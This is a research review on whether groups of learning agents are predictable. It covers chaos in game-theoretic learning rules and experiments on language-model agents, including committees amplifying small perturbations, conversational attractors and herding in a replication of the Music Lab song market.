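The problem remains when those assumptions are relaxed. *Coupled Replicator Equations* adds memory decay to the same kind of learner and finds repeating cycles, irregular bursts and chaos. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can occur when each player has only two moves, and that it remains well defined when learning is noisy. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found persistent cycles among people playing in random pairs in a laboratory, although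 a cycle is much easier to forecast than chaos.

### Memory, payoffs and the number of players

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Each player keeps a score *Q*ᵢ for every move and updates it by

*Q*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − α)·*Q*ᵢ(*t*) + average payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current strategy,

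then plays move *i* with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q*ᵢ). The parameter α sets how fast the player forgets. At α = 0.1 an old payoff loses half its weight in about 7 rounds, and at α = 0.01 in 69. The parameter β sets how strongly a difference in score affects the choice. Galla and Farmer also varied Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, summarise the results and include games with positive Γ, in which the players' interests partly coincide. For two players the pattern is roughly this:

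| Payoffs | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum (Γ = −1) | One fixed point | One fixed point, unless players forget almost nothing |
| Partly opposed or unrelated (Γ up to 0) | One fixed point | Cycles or chaos |
| Partly shared (Γ above 0) | One fixed point | Many fixed points |

At a fixed point, the agents' strategies stop changing. When there are many fixed points, every run settles at one of them, but the starting conditions determine which one. So a group whose members have similar goals can be steady within a run and still be hard to predict before the run starts.

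Forgetting damps the feedback between players because it keeps pulling the scores back towards zero, where all moves are equally likely. But players with very short memories are easy to predict partly because they hardly respond to payoffs. At a fixed point, each score equals the move's payoff divided by α, so the probability of a move is proportional to e^(payoff·β/α). A move whose payoff is 1 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely when α/β is 0.5, but only 1.2 times as likely when α/β is 5.

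The chaos in these games is also much harder to forecast than the chaos in rock-paper-scissors. The strategies of Galla and Farmer's players moved through a space of 98 dimensions, and a move's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² between periods of use. Payoffs alternated between quiet spells and sudden bursts, as returns do in financial markets. An observer can forecast a cycle or low-dimensional chaos by searching the record for a similar moment and seeing what came next, but in high-dimensional chaos no record of reasonable length contains one. Sato and colleagues put the practical limit for this method at about five dimensions.

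Sanders and colleagues extended the model to *p* players, with each player's payoff depending on what all the others do. When payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many moves, learning settles only if

α/β > √(e·(*p* − 1)).

The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. It rises because every other player is a separate source of disturbance. The variances of independent disturbances add up, so their typical combined size grows with the square root of the number of other players, and forgetting has to be stronger to damp them. For large groups, the threshold is nearly the same for all negative values of Γ. Even zero-sum games have a chaotic region once there are three players, although with two players they settle with any amount of forgetting.

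This evidence is mostly analytical, because simulating a game with ten players and ten moves each requires a hundred billion random payoffs. The simulations stopped at five players with four moves each, where the formula was noticeably less accurate than for two players with fifty moves each. The boundary can also be very sharp. In examples with three players, 20 moves and β = 0.05, the strategies followed a cycle at α = 0.038 and a chaotic path at α = 0.037, though near the boundary a new random draw of payoffs can also change the behaviour.

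Large groups need not become chaotic, however, because agents rarely interact with everyone. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2023) repeated the analysis for networks in which each agent plays only against its neighbours and all agents have the same number of neighbours. Stability then depended on that number and not on the size of the group. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024), which compared a ring of 15 agents with a fully connected group of 15, likewise concludes that a designer can add agents to a weakly connected network without making it less stable. As with agents that pass messages, stability depends on the total influence on each agent.

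The structure of a game can give some warning that players who keep adapting to one another will not settle into stable strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found that such cycles of best replies predict when six well-known learning rules fail to converge, and that they dominate in complicated, competitive games.

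### Learning in steps

Two-player zero-sum games look like the safest case in the table only if the players forget past payoffs. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* that multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule without forgetting, is chaotic in zero-sum games. An agent using this rule keeps a running total of what each move would have earned and chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(η·total), where η is the step size.

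Matching pennies shows where the trouble comes from. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Let *u* be the first player's lean towards heads, meaning η times the gap between its totals for heads and tails, and let *v* be the second player's. Near the equilibrium, where both leans are small,

*u*(*t*+1) = *u*(*t*) + η·*v*(*t*) and *v*(*t*+1) = *v*(*t*) − η·*u*(*t*).

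Squaring and adding shows that *u*² + *v*² grows by a factor of 1 + η² every round. Each player corrects for the other's previous move, so its correction is always a round late. With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium doubles in about 139 rounds, as does the gap between two nearby starts. Halving the step size increases the doubling time to about 555 rounds but does not stop the growth. If each player instead forgets 1% of its totals every round, the factor at η = 0.1 becomes 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.990, and the players spiral inwards.

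The theorem still holds under many changes, such as when players use different rules from the same broad family, when they slowly reduce their step sizes, or when many agents interact in a network. However, it concerns the running totals, which can diverge without much effect on behaviour. For example, leans of 10 and 20 are far apart, but both mean playing heads more than 99.99% of the time. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) acknowledge this limit and also prove that in rock-paper-scissors, some starting strategies arbitrarily close to the equilibrium lead to long periods in which each player plays almost only one move.

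### When learning settles

A small change to the rule, called optimistic multiplicative weights, reverses the result. It counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before it, which in effect extrapolates the opponent's latest move in the same direction. In matching pennies, this compensates for the late correction, so *u*² + *v*² shrinks by about 1% a round at η = 0.1 instead of growing by 1%.

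No single rule is stable in every game. Cheung and Piliouras (2020) prove that in coordination games, where both players always receive the same payoff, the optimistic rule is chaotic and the ordinary rule contracts. An engineer who chose the optimistic rule because it worked well in competitive games could have picked the wrong one for a team. Even contraction does not guarantee a predictable result. If both players win when their coins match, the ordinary rule reduces their disagreement but amplifies any preference they share, so they settle on heads or tails depending on which they favored at the start.

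The most general positive result is for potential games, in which a single quantity falls whenever any agent improves its own outcome. Traffic is the usual example. When a driver moves to a faster road, this quantity falls for the whole population, and if the steps are small it reaches a minimum, which is an equilibrium. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that a very large population choosing between two roads converges in this way when learning is slow enough, but not when it is fast.

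Suppose the delay on each road is proportional to its traffic, and the delays are equal when a share *b* of drivers takes the first road. If all drivers learn at the same rate *r* by multiplicative weights, the share *x* on the first road changes by

ln[*x*′/(1 − *x*′)] = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] − *r*·(*x* − *b*),

where *x*′ is the share in the next round. A small deviation from *b* is multiplied each round by 1 − *r*·*b*(1 − *b*). With *b* = 0.3, the deviation dies away if *r* is below about 9.5. At *r* = 5, a share of 0.4 becomes 0.288 and then 0.300. At *r* = 12, a share of 0.31 becomes 0.285, 0.323, 0.266 and 0.353, because too many drivers switch at once and then too many switch back. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if the two roads differ and everyone learns fast enough, the result is chaos, in the sense that many pairs of paths come arbitrarily close and then separate again, infinitely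 often. That is a weaker property than sensitive dependence from every start, which they call only possible. Variety among the drivers does not prevent it, since a simulated population of 999 types with different starting habits and a range of learning rates was chaotic too.

### Predicting a path and predicting an average

The same equation shows that an average can be predictable when the path is not. Adding it up over *T* rounds cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves

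average of *x* = *b* + (*L*₀ − *L*_T)/(*r*·*T*),

where *L* is ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] at the start and at the end. Once the swings have reached their usual range, *L* stays within a band of width *r*, so the average is within 1/*T* of *b*. After a thousand rounds a forecaster can give the average share on the first road to within 0.001 without knowing the learning rate, the starting share or anything about the chaos in between. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the average also converges for mixed populations.

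A road builder could use this average to estimate wear over ten years, but it would not help a driver choose a road for tomorrow. The average also doesn't show the extra delay caused by fluctuations. In this model, the total delay exceeds its equilibrium value by the variance of *x* divided by *b*(1 − *b*), so a share that alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 has the correct average of 0.3 but causes 19% more delay. The forecast may also fail for individual drivers, because the average behaviour of one type of driver can differ from what it would be at equilibrium, and a single agent's average may not converge at all.

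In zero-sum games, too, the average can differ greatly from what happens in a given round. Sato and colleagues' players earn the equilibrium payoff on average, but their payoffs swing more from round to round than they would in equilibrium play. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) give the example of two political parties that are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

Short forecasts are also possible under chaos. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.049, an observer who knows the strategies to one part in a thousand can forecast them to about one part in ten for some 94 units of time. Averages over time are less useful in games with many fixed points, because each run has its own average and a forecaster still has to guess where the run will settle.

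### Language-model agents as learners

These results have to be reinterpreted for language-model agents. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so an agent adapts mainly through its context and any notes it keeps. How much it forgets then depends on how much history its software includes in that context. An agent that sees only the last ten rounds has a shorter memory than one that rereads a complete log, whatever model each runs on. β corresponds to how strongly an agent responds to a small difference in past payoffs, which nobody sets directly.

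*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) tests how the information given to agents affects their behaviour in repeated routing games, where agents choose paths through a network. The experimenters varied how much the agents learned about past actions and rewards, and whether they received the full chat history or a summary. Behaviour was closer to equilibrium with a suitable summary than with the full history. This loosely fits the theory, since a summary discards detail that an agent might otherwise overreact to, but a summary may also be easier for a model to use. In either case, developers can change how a group behaves by changing how the history is presented to its agents, without changing the model.

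*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes the strongest argument for convergence. It proves that agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs about their opponents by Bayes' rule and eventually learn to choose the best response. These agents model their opponents instead of just repeating what worked well, and their beliefs should shift less as evidence accumulates, so in effect they become slow learners. The paper tests this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself in five repeated games. Copies of one model can probably predict each other more easily than different models could, and the proof guarantees eventual convergence without establishing how many rounds it takes.

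A stable outcome can also be a bad one. The same paper proves that agents which only predict the next move and respond to it still settle, but near an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual betrayal. Some models do not seem to play this way. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), pairs of agents running on Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Large became more cooperative over the rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while other models varied more from round to round. Payoffs also varied less between agents with similar assigned personalities than between mismatched ones. Predicting these older models would have required a separate forecast for each pairing, even in a game with two possible moves.

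The chaos results apply more directly when developers train systems against each other, because training adjusts parameters step by step, much as the learning rules do. Cheung and Piliouras (2019) present their theorem as a warning about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images or other data and a second tries to distinguish that data from real examples. When agents adapt through text, random word choice can make two runs diverge even if they start from identical histories. To test for chaos, an experimenter could change one payoff in one agent's history and compare that run with an unchanged one. The gap between them would be evidence that the agents' adaptation amplified the change only if it grew faster than the gap between runs with identical histories.

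## Experiments with two or a few language models that read each other's output

Much of the variation in a solo baseline comes from sampling. A model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token with a lower score. At temperature 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Even at this setting, rounding can change the answer from one run to the next.

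### Variation within one model

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. On a graphics processor, the order depends partly on how many requests are processed together, so one user's request can change the rounding in another's.

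*Numerical Instability and Chaos* traces such errors through two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The experimenters added tiny numbers to the internal representation of a prompt and recorded how the model's final internal state changed. They describe three regimes:

- **Constant:** the added number is so small that it rounds away, and the final state stays identical to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** the added number survives and sets off rounding errors that grow from layer to layer, so the result depends mainly on rounding.
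- **Signal-dominated:** the added number is large enough for its own effect to outweigh the rounding.

In Llama, the constant regime ended at about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ on average, and this limit was similar in all 4,096 directions tested. More precise arithmetic moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

A rounding error changes a model's text only if it changes which token the model picks, which usually requires a near-tie between tokens. When agents exchange text, the error therefore reaches the next agent only if it has changed a token. The experimenters constructed a near-tie and added numbers from a fine grid, none larger than 10⁻⁸. About 16% of pairs of neighbouring points led to different tokens. The paper suggests that rounding causes a significant share of the failures that other researchers recorded in multi-agent software, but none of its experiments tested this or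 any interaction between models.

To study what happens after a token changes, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, at temperature 0 on slightly altered versions of the same internal prompt. In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs first produced identical text while the difference persisted inside the model. Then one token differed, the model read that token back as part of its context, and the texts quickly separated. Because the separation came in jumps, the exponential curve used to estimate a Lyapunov exponent fitted poorly, so they also counted the tokens produced before the first difference.

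They also limited how far back the model could read. With an intermediate window, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and the runs never separated. With a long window, the runs separated after a delay. The study shows that a model writing alone already has a feedback loop, since it rereads its own words, but it didn't test interaction between models either.

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed a model a weighted average of all the tokens it might have written instead of one chosen token. Choosing a token can remove small numerical differences, but the average kept them in the loop. The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network. Jones then ran each loop twice from the same start on a model with half a billion parameters, changing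 only how the computer grouped the requests. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

In this artificial setting, measurements of one model helped predict how a pair would behave. When Jones coupled two copies of the loop, the difference between them grew at roughly the rate that theory predicts from a single loop's Lyapunov exponent. Whether the copies locked together was harder to predict, because it also depended on how they started and how long they ran. The same calculation may not work for ordinary agents, because they choose tokens and accumulate context.

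### Committees that start from almost the same text

Even if each model is sensitive to small differences, a group could either amplify them or average them out. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested this with committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with greedy decoding and a fixed hardware configuration, so exact repeats gave identical transcripts. The experimenters then reworded each question or changed its formatting in 19 ways that preserved every fact, number and option.

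In nearly all of the 12 scenarios, the average preferences of committees given different wordings moved further apart during discussion, and rewording often changed the final decision. To see what the discussion added, Shimao and colleagues also had the agents judge each version once, without talking. The decision then often varied less between wordings, though not in every scenario, and the drop was clearest where the committees had been most sensitive to wording. This supports the view that discussion usually amplified differences that the wording had already created.

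Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through commercial services at temperature 0, this time repeating the same prompt about 20 times. They fitted a growth rate, λ, to the distance between repeats from round 3 to round 20. The results for one health-policy scenario were:

| Committee | λ per round | Growth in distance implied over rounds 3–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
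| Same model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

A positive λ is weak evidence of amplification here, because random drift would also produce one. If each committee's preferences took an independent random step every round, with no feedback, the distance between two repeats would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and the same fit would give a λ of about 0.05. Only the committee of different models without roles has a λ much higher than that. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that these repeats are a weaker test of how small differences grow than their reworded questions, where no new noise enters after the start.

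The table is more useful for comparing designs. Assigning roles raised λ when all the agents ran on one model but lowered it when they ran on several. A designer who had tested each change separately would have expected combining roles with several models to be the least stable choice.

Memory had a more consistent effect. In all four scenarios tested, λ was lower when each agent could read only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15. This fits the theory of learning agents, in which forgetting damps feedback. It also fits the finding that reasoning traces never separated when the model could not read back to the altered prompt.

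Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced how a change at a single token can affect a committee's decision. They replayed a discussion exactly, perturbed the model's internal state at one chosen token, and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 where one token had a clear lead. The perturbations ranged up to the full size of the internal state, far larger than a rounding error, so these rates do not measure how often such changes would occur in ordinary use.

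They then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. The wording differed afterward in all 15 discussions. Three reached a different decision, and a fourth reached the same decision but with different final preferences. The other agents apparently ignored or absorbed most of the changes. The experiment shows that changing one token can change a committee's decision, but not that a committee is more sensitive than a model working alone, because Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did not run matched single agents for comparison.

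### Two copies of GPT-2

Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, included the missing solo baseline in a much simpler experiment. They gave two identical copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, the same opening topic, the shape of the Earth. Each copy wrote up to 35 tokens a round for 200 rounds. Its prompt contained earlier messages of its own and, if it was a receiver, up to three of the other copy's latest five messages. The four conditions were no exchange, messages from the first copy to the second only, from the second to the first only, and both ways. Li and colleagues ran each condition ten times with matched random seeds, at temperatures of 0.01 and 0.10.

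A classifier sorted each round into failed generation, a category called D, or other output. The classifier's code defines D, and Li and colleagues compare how often it occurs in different conditions without interpreting its absolute level. At temperature 0.01, D made up about 4% of rounds for a copy that ran alone or only sent messages, and about 25% for a copy that received them. When the messages went the other way, the other copy changed instead, and when they went both ways, both copies produced a lot of D.

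With one-way messages, the gap between the copies was 24 percentage points in one direction and 17 in the other, both more than nine standard errors from zero. With no exchange, the gap was half a point, which was within the margin of error. At temperature 0.10, the one-way gaps fell to about 16 points. One could therefore forecast the receiver's behaviour from earlier runs of the pair, but not from a test of either copy alone.

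The effect did not require live feedback. Li and colleagues replaced the sender with a recording of a third copy that had run separately, and the receiver's D rate exceeded the sender's by 22 points, compared with an average of 21 for live messages. Giving the receiver more of its own earlier output produced a gap of only 3 points, so the larger gap required text from another run, not just more text. A developer could test for effects of this kind without running the agents together, by giving one agent recorded messages from the others. Such a test would miss any behaviour that arises only when the other agents respond.

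Part of the rise in D may simply reflect the receiver failing less often than the sender. At temperature 0.01 the receiver's failure rate was 60 percentage points lower, so the sender must have failed to produce usable text in at least 60% of rounds. If a third of successful rounds fell into D for both copies, a copy that succeeded in 13% of rounds would have a D rate of about 4%, and one that succeeded in 73% would have a rate of about 24%. These rates are close to the measured ones, even though the example assumes the same mix of successful output for both copies. Li and colleagues report that the gap between the copies persists when they exclude failed rounds, so the difference in failure rates cannot explain everything. The remaining gap is a better guide to how the messages changed what the receiver wrote.

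GPT-2 is a poor substitute for current agents. It learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Current agents usually run on models with billions of parameters that are also trained to answer requests, keep to a role and use tools. These models seldom fail to write anything usable, so they have no obvious counterpart to the failures that the messages reduced in GPT-2. Instruction training might make a model ignore irrelevant messages, or it might make the model follow them more readily. Li and colleagues compare their setup to small models running on phones, though many of those also have instruction training. The result shows that the effect is possible, but experimenters would have to measure its size again in any newer model.

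The order of messages can matter too. In one archived example, Li and colleagues sent GPT-2 the same five prewritten questions in two orders, and each answer became part of the context for the next question. Four questions were about causing harm, and one asked whether vaccines are bad. When the vaccine question came last, after answers that mostly endorsed harm, the model answered that vaccines are bad. When it came first, the model answered that they are good, and it answered each later question with "Yes" followed by a string of "No". We can't tell from one pair of runs how often this happens. But if several agents report to a shared log as they finish, a short delay in one can change the order in which the others read the reports.

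### Conversations that converge

Feeding output back can also remove differences. In a transmission chain, each model rewrites the previous model's text, as GPT-3.5 did with the news articles that gradually lost their facts. Some chains stop drifting. Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in which models repeatedly paraphrased a text and the result settled into a stable cycle of two versions. Such a cycle is an attractor, a pattern of behaviour that many different starting points lead to.

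Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes the best-known attractor in conversation. Ko and Geiping write that when copies of the model talked to each other, they repeatedly moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words, an ending known as "spiritual bliss". One hypothesis is that each copy replied with a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, which would create a feedback loop with a gain above 1.

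Only some newer models behave this way. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) divided such dialogues into six phases, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases, spiritual convergence and compression into symbols, in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The ending therefore also occurs in models other than Claude, and knowing a model's developer is not enough to predict whether it will occur.

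Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a more ordinary task. Pairs of agents, each running on one of seven models, debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Ko and Geiping represented the meaning and style of each reply as a list of 384 numbers. When both agents ran on the same model, the debates began similarly by this measure and moved towards an ending characteristic of that model. Claude Haiku, for example, often began commenting on the conversation itself. The same pattern appeared when neither agent had a side to defend.

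Ko and Geiping's score does not show that these endings are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both models, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with the same distribution of endings would score about 2. Most of the reported values are between 1.5 and 2.4. The selected debates that they repeated with three random seeds are better evidence, because they returned to similar regions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* also found that endpoints from different seeds clustered by model, with some overlap.

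When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the final replies were on average 24% closer together than the endings each model usually reached when talking to itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partner's usual ending on average, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. The replies also ended up off the line between the two usual endings, by about 0.8 of its length, although some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. A forecaster who had watched each model talk to itself could thus estimate which one would move more, but not exactly where the pair would finish.

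An agent's assigned position did not reliably predict its later stance either. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift towards neutrality whether they were told to support or oppose a proposal, and in some debates a GPT agent told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. An operator relying on an agent to argue against a plan would need to check that it still did so after 20 turns.

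Convergence can also mean that a conversation stops producing anything new. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025) found that many exchanges between two models became repetitive after some steps, even without instructions or shared memory. The 50-token limit on replies often cut sentences short, which may have affected this pattern. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested larger groups, in which three copies of a model interacted for 200 rounds with no outside task. Each model had three replicate runs.

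These findings are compatible with the divergence among the committees. The committees had to choose among three options, so a small shift in preferences could change the result. The conversation studies measured broad themes and style, which can be the same in two transcripts that have almost no sentences in common. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict that two agents will end by praising each other, but not what they will decide. Even the general way a conversation ends may not appear in a test with one question and one answer, because it takes many turns to develop.

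## Experiments that rerun the same population of agents many times

A single run of a group of agents doesn't show how easily the outcome could have been different. The most direct way to find out is to run the same population many times from the same start and compare the spread of outcomes with that of equally large groups whose agents don't interact. If the outcomes vary more when the agents interact, interaction has made them less predictable.

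The baseline also accounts for causes that the agents share, such as a model's tendency to choose one option, because these affect both sets of groups. The drawback is that each repeat requires a whole new population.

### Music Lab

Sociologists first used this design on people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, asked why experts so often fail to predict hit songs, even though hits are far more successful than the average song. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each participant either to an independent condition, which showed only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds", which also showed how often earlier participants in the same world had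 downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, and participants could not see the counts from other worlds.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second showed them in a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded, which made the counts harder to ignore. In both experiments, a song's share of downloads differed more between social worlds than between random halves of the independent population, and the differences were larger with the sorted list. Songs that were popular in the independent condition rarely did very badly in the social worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

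Salganik and colleagues describe this unpredictability as inherent to the process. The eight worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable audiences, so studying the songs or audiences further would not have shown which song would become the most popular in a given world. A real market has only one history, and its hits can look inevitable afterwards because so many people seem to agree about them.

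### Measuring unpredictability

To put a number on these differences, Salganik and colleagues took each song and averaged the gap in its market share over all pairs of worlds:

*u*ᵢ = average of |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)| over all pairs of worlds *j* and *k*,

where *p*ⱼ(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all downloads in world *j*. The unpredictability of the whole market, *U*, is the average of *u*ᵢ over all the songs.

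Suppose a market has two songs, A and B, and three worlds in which A receives 80%, 50% and 20% of the downloads. The pairs of worlds differ by 30, 60 and 30 percentage points, so *u* for song A is the average, 0.40. Song B's shares are 20%, 50% and 80%, which give the same value, so *U* is also 0.40. If participants chose alone and A's shares were 52%, 50% and 49%, *U* would be 0.02.

The scale of *U* depends on the number of songs. Multiplying *U* by half that number gives the average fraction of downloads that would have to move to other songs to make one world's chart match another's. In the two-song example, this fraction is 40%. With 48 songs, *U* reaches its maximum of 2/48, or about 0.042, when no two worlds have a downloaded song in common. Even a *U* of 0.03 is therefore large, because it means that 72% of downloads would have to move.

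### Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with 13 language models in place of people. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned about them or their popularity in training, and they gave the agents only the titles and lyrics, without sound. Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent read all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

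For each model, 1,440 agents in an independent world saw no counts. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts beside titles in random order, which Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. In another eight worlds of the same size, the agents saw the titles sorted by count, which they call strong influence. The whole experiment used 168,480 agents. To get a baseline for worlds of 720 agents, the experimenters randomly split each independent world in half, measured the difference between the halves, and averaged the result over a thousand splits.

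*U* was close to zero for every model when its agents chose alone, and it rose in every model under both kinds of influence. For the eight models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, *U* averaged 0.0029 when agents chose alone and 0.0292 under strong influence, when they saw the sorted counts. At those averages, about 7% of recommendations would have to move to make two groups' charts match if the agents chose alone, and about 70% under strong influence. For the five reasoning models, about 37% would have to move under strong influence.

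The non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as the Music Lab participants under both kinds of influence. The reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

Making each agent less random did not make the groups more predictable. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, *U* under strong influence rose slightly to 0.0306, while the baseline hardly changed. One would expect this if most of the spread came from feedback on early choices, since a little randomness at the start is enough to trigger that feedback. Letting agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four reduced *U* under strong influence only a little, from 0.0239 to 0.0201 across all 13 models.

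A shared cause can also concentrate agents' choices without any interaction. In the independent worlds, where each agent chose alone, agents running on one model concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when recommendations are spread evenly across songs and approaches 1 when one song gets them all, averaged 0.446 for the models and 0.187 for people. But random halves of the same independent world favoured nearly the same songs, so a forecaster who had seen one half could have predicted the other.

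### The first 30 agents

Although nobody could have known the winning songs before a run began, they became clear surprisingly early. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among the remaining 690. They also compared its share in the influenced worlds with its share in the independent world. The correlations under strong influence were:

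| Population | First 30 with later agents | Influenced worlds with independent world |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Non-reasoning models (average) | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.12 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents in a world predicted its result better than the 1,440 agents in the independent world did for all 13 models. Under weak influence, they did so for 12. If tastes alone decided the result, the 1,440 agents should have been the better predictor, because they are a much larger sample of a model's tastes. The history of each world therefore mattered. A high value in the first column is not enough to show that later agents copied earlier ones, because both may have liked the same songs. For people, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted.

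A forecaster could therefore predict more once a run had started. Before a run, the forecaster could use earlier replicates to estimate how far apart the charts were likely to be and which songs had better chances, but not to tell which song would win. After 30 of the 720 agents had chosen, the forecaster could predict the rest of the chart quite well for most models, and almost perfectly for Gemma 3 4B.

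### Whether cascades correct themselves

An early accident matters less if later choices undo it. To test whether this happens, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's sequence of choices in half and compared the popularity ranking in each half with the independent ranking. If the second half is closer to the independent ranking, the group is moving back towards what its members would have chosen alone.

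Among people, song rankings moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 social worlds. The average rank correlation with independent popularity rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when the songs were in random order, and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were sorted. The groups of agents did not reliably do the same. Some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might have shown some correction.

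In an earlier experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how well people recover from a false start by inverting the true popularity of songs in an online market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but songs with high independent appeal eventually recovered. Self-correction among people is therefore far from complete, and it works best when some options are clearly better than others.

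### Capability and the limits of the song experiment

More capable models tended to show less amplification. Hashemi and colleagues divided each model's *U* under influence by its *U* when alone, and compared this ratio with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence, but even the most capable models did not correct themselves reliably. With only 13 models, it is hard to tell whether general capability or reasoning before answering made the difference, because the reasoning models averaged 32 points on the index and the others 11.

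When agents could read 12 sets of lyrics, the average ratio under strong influence rose from 8.6 to 13.0 even though *U* under influence fell, because the baseline fell more. *U* is therefore more useful to an operator who wants to know how different two runs may be, while the ratio helps show how much of that difference comes from interaction.

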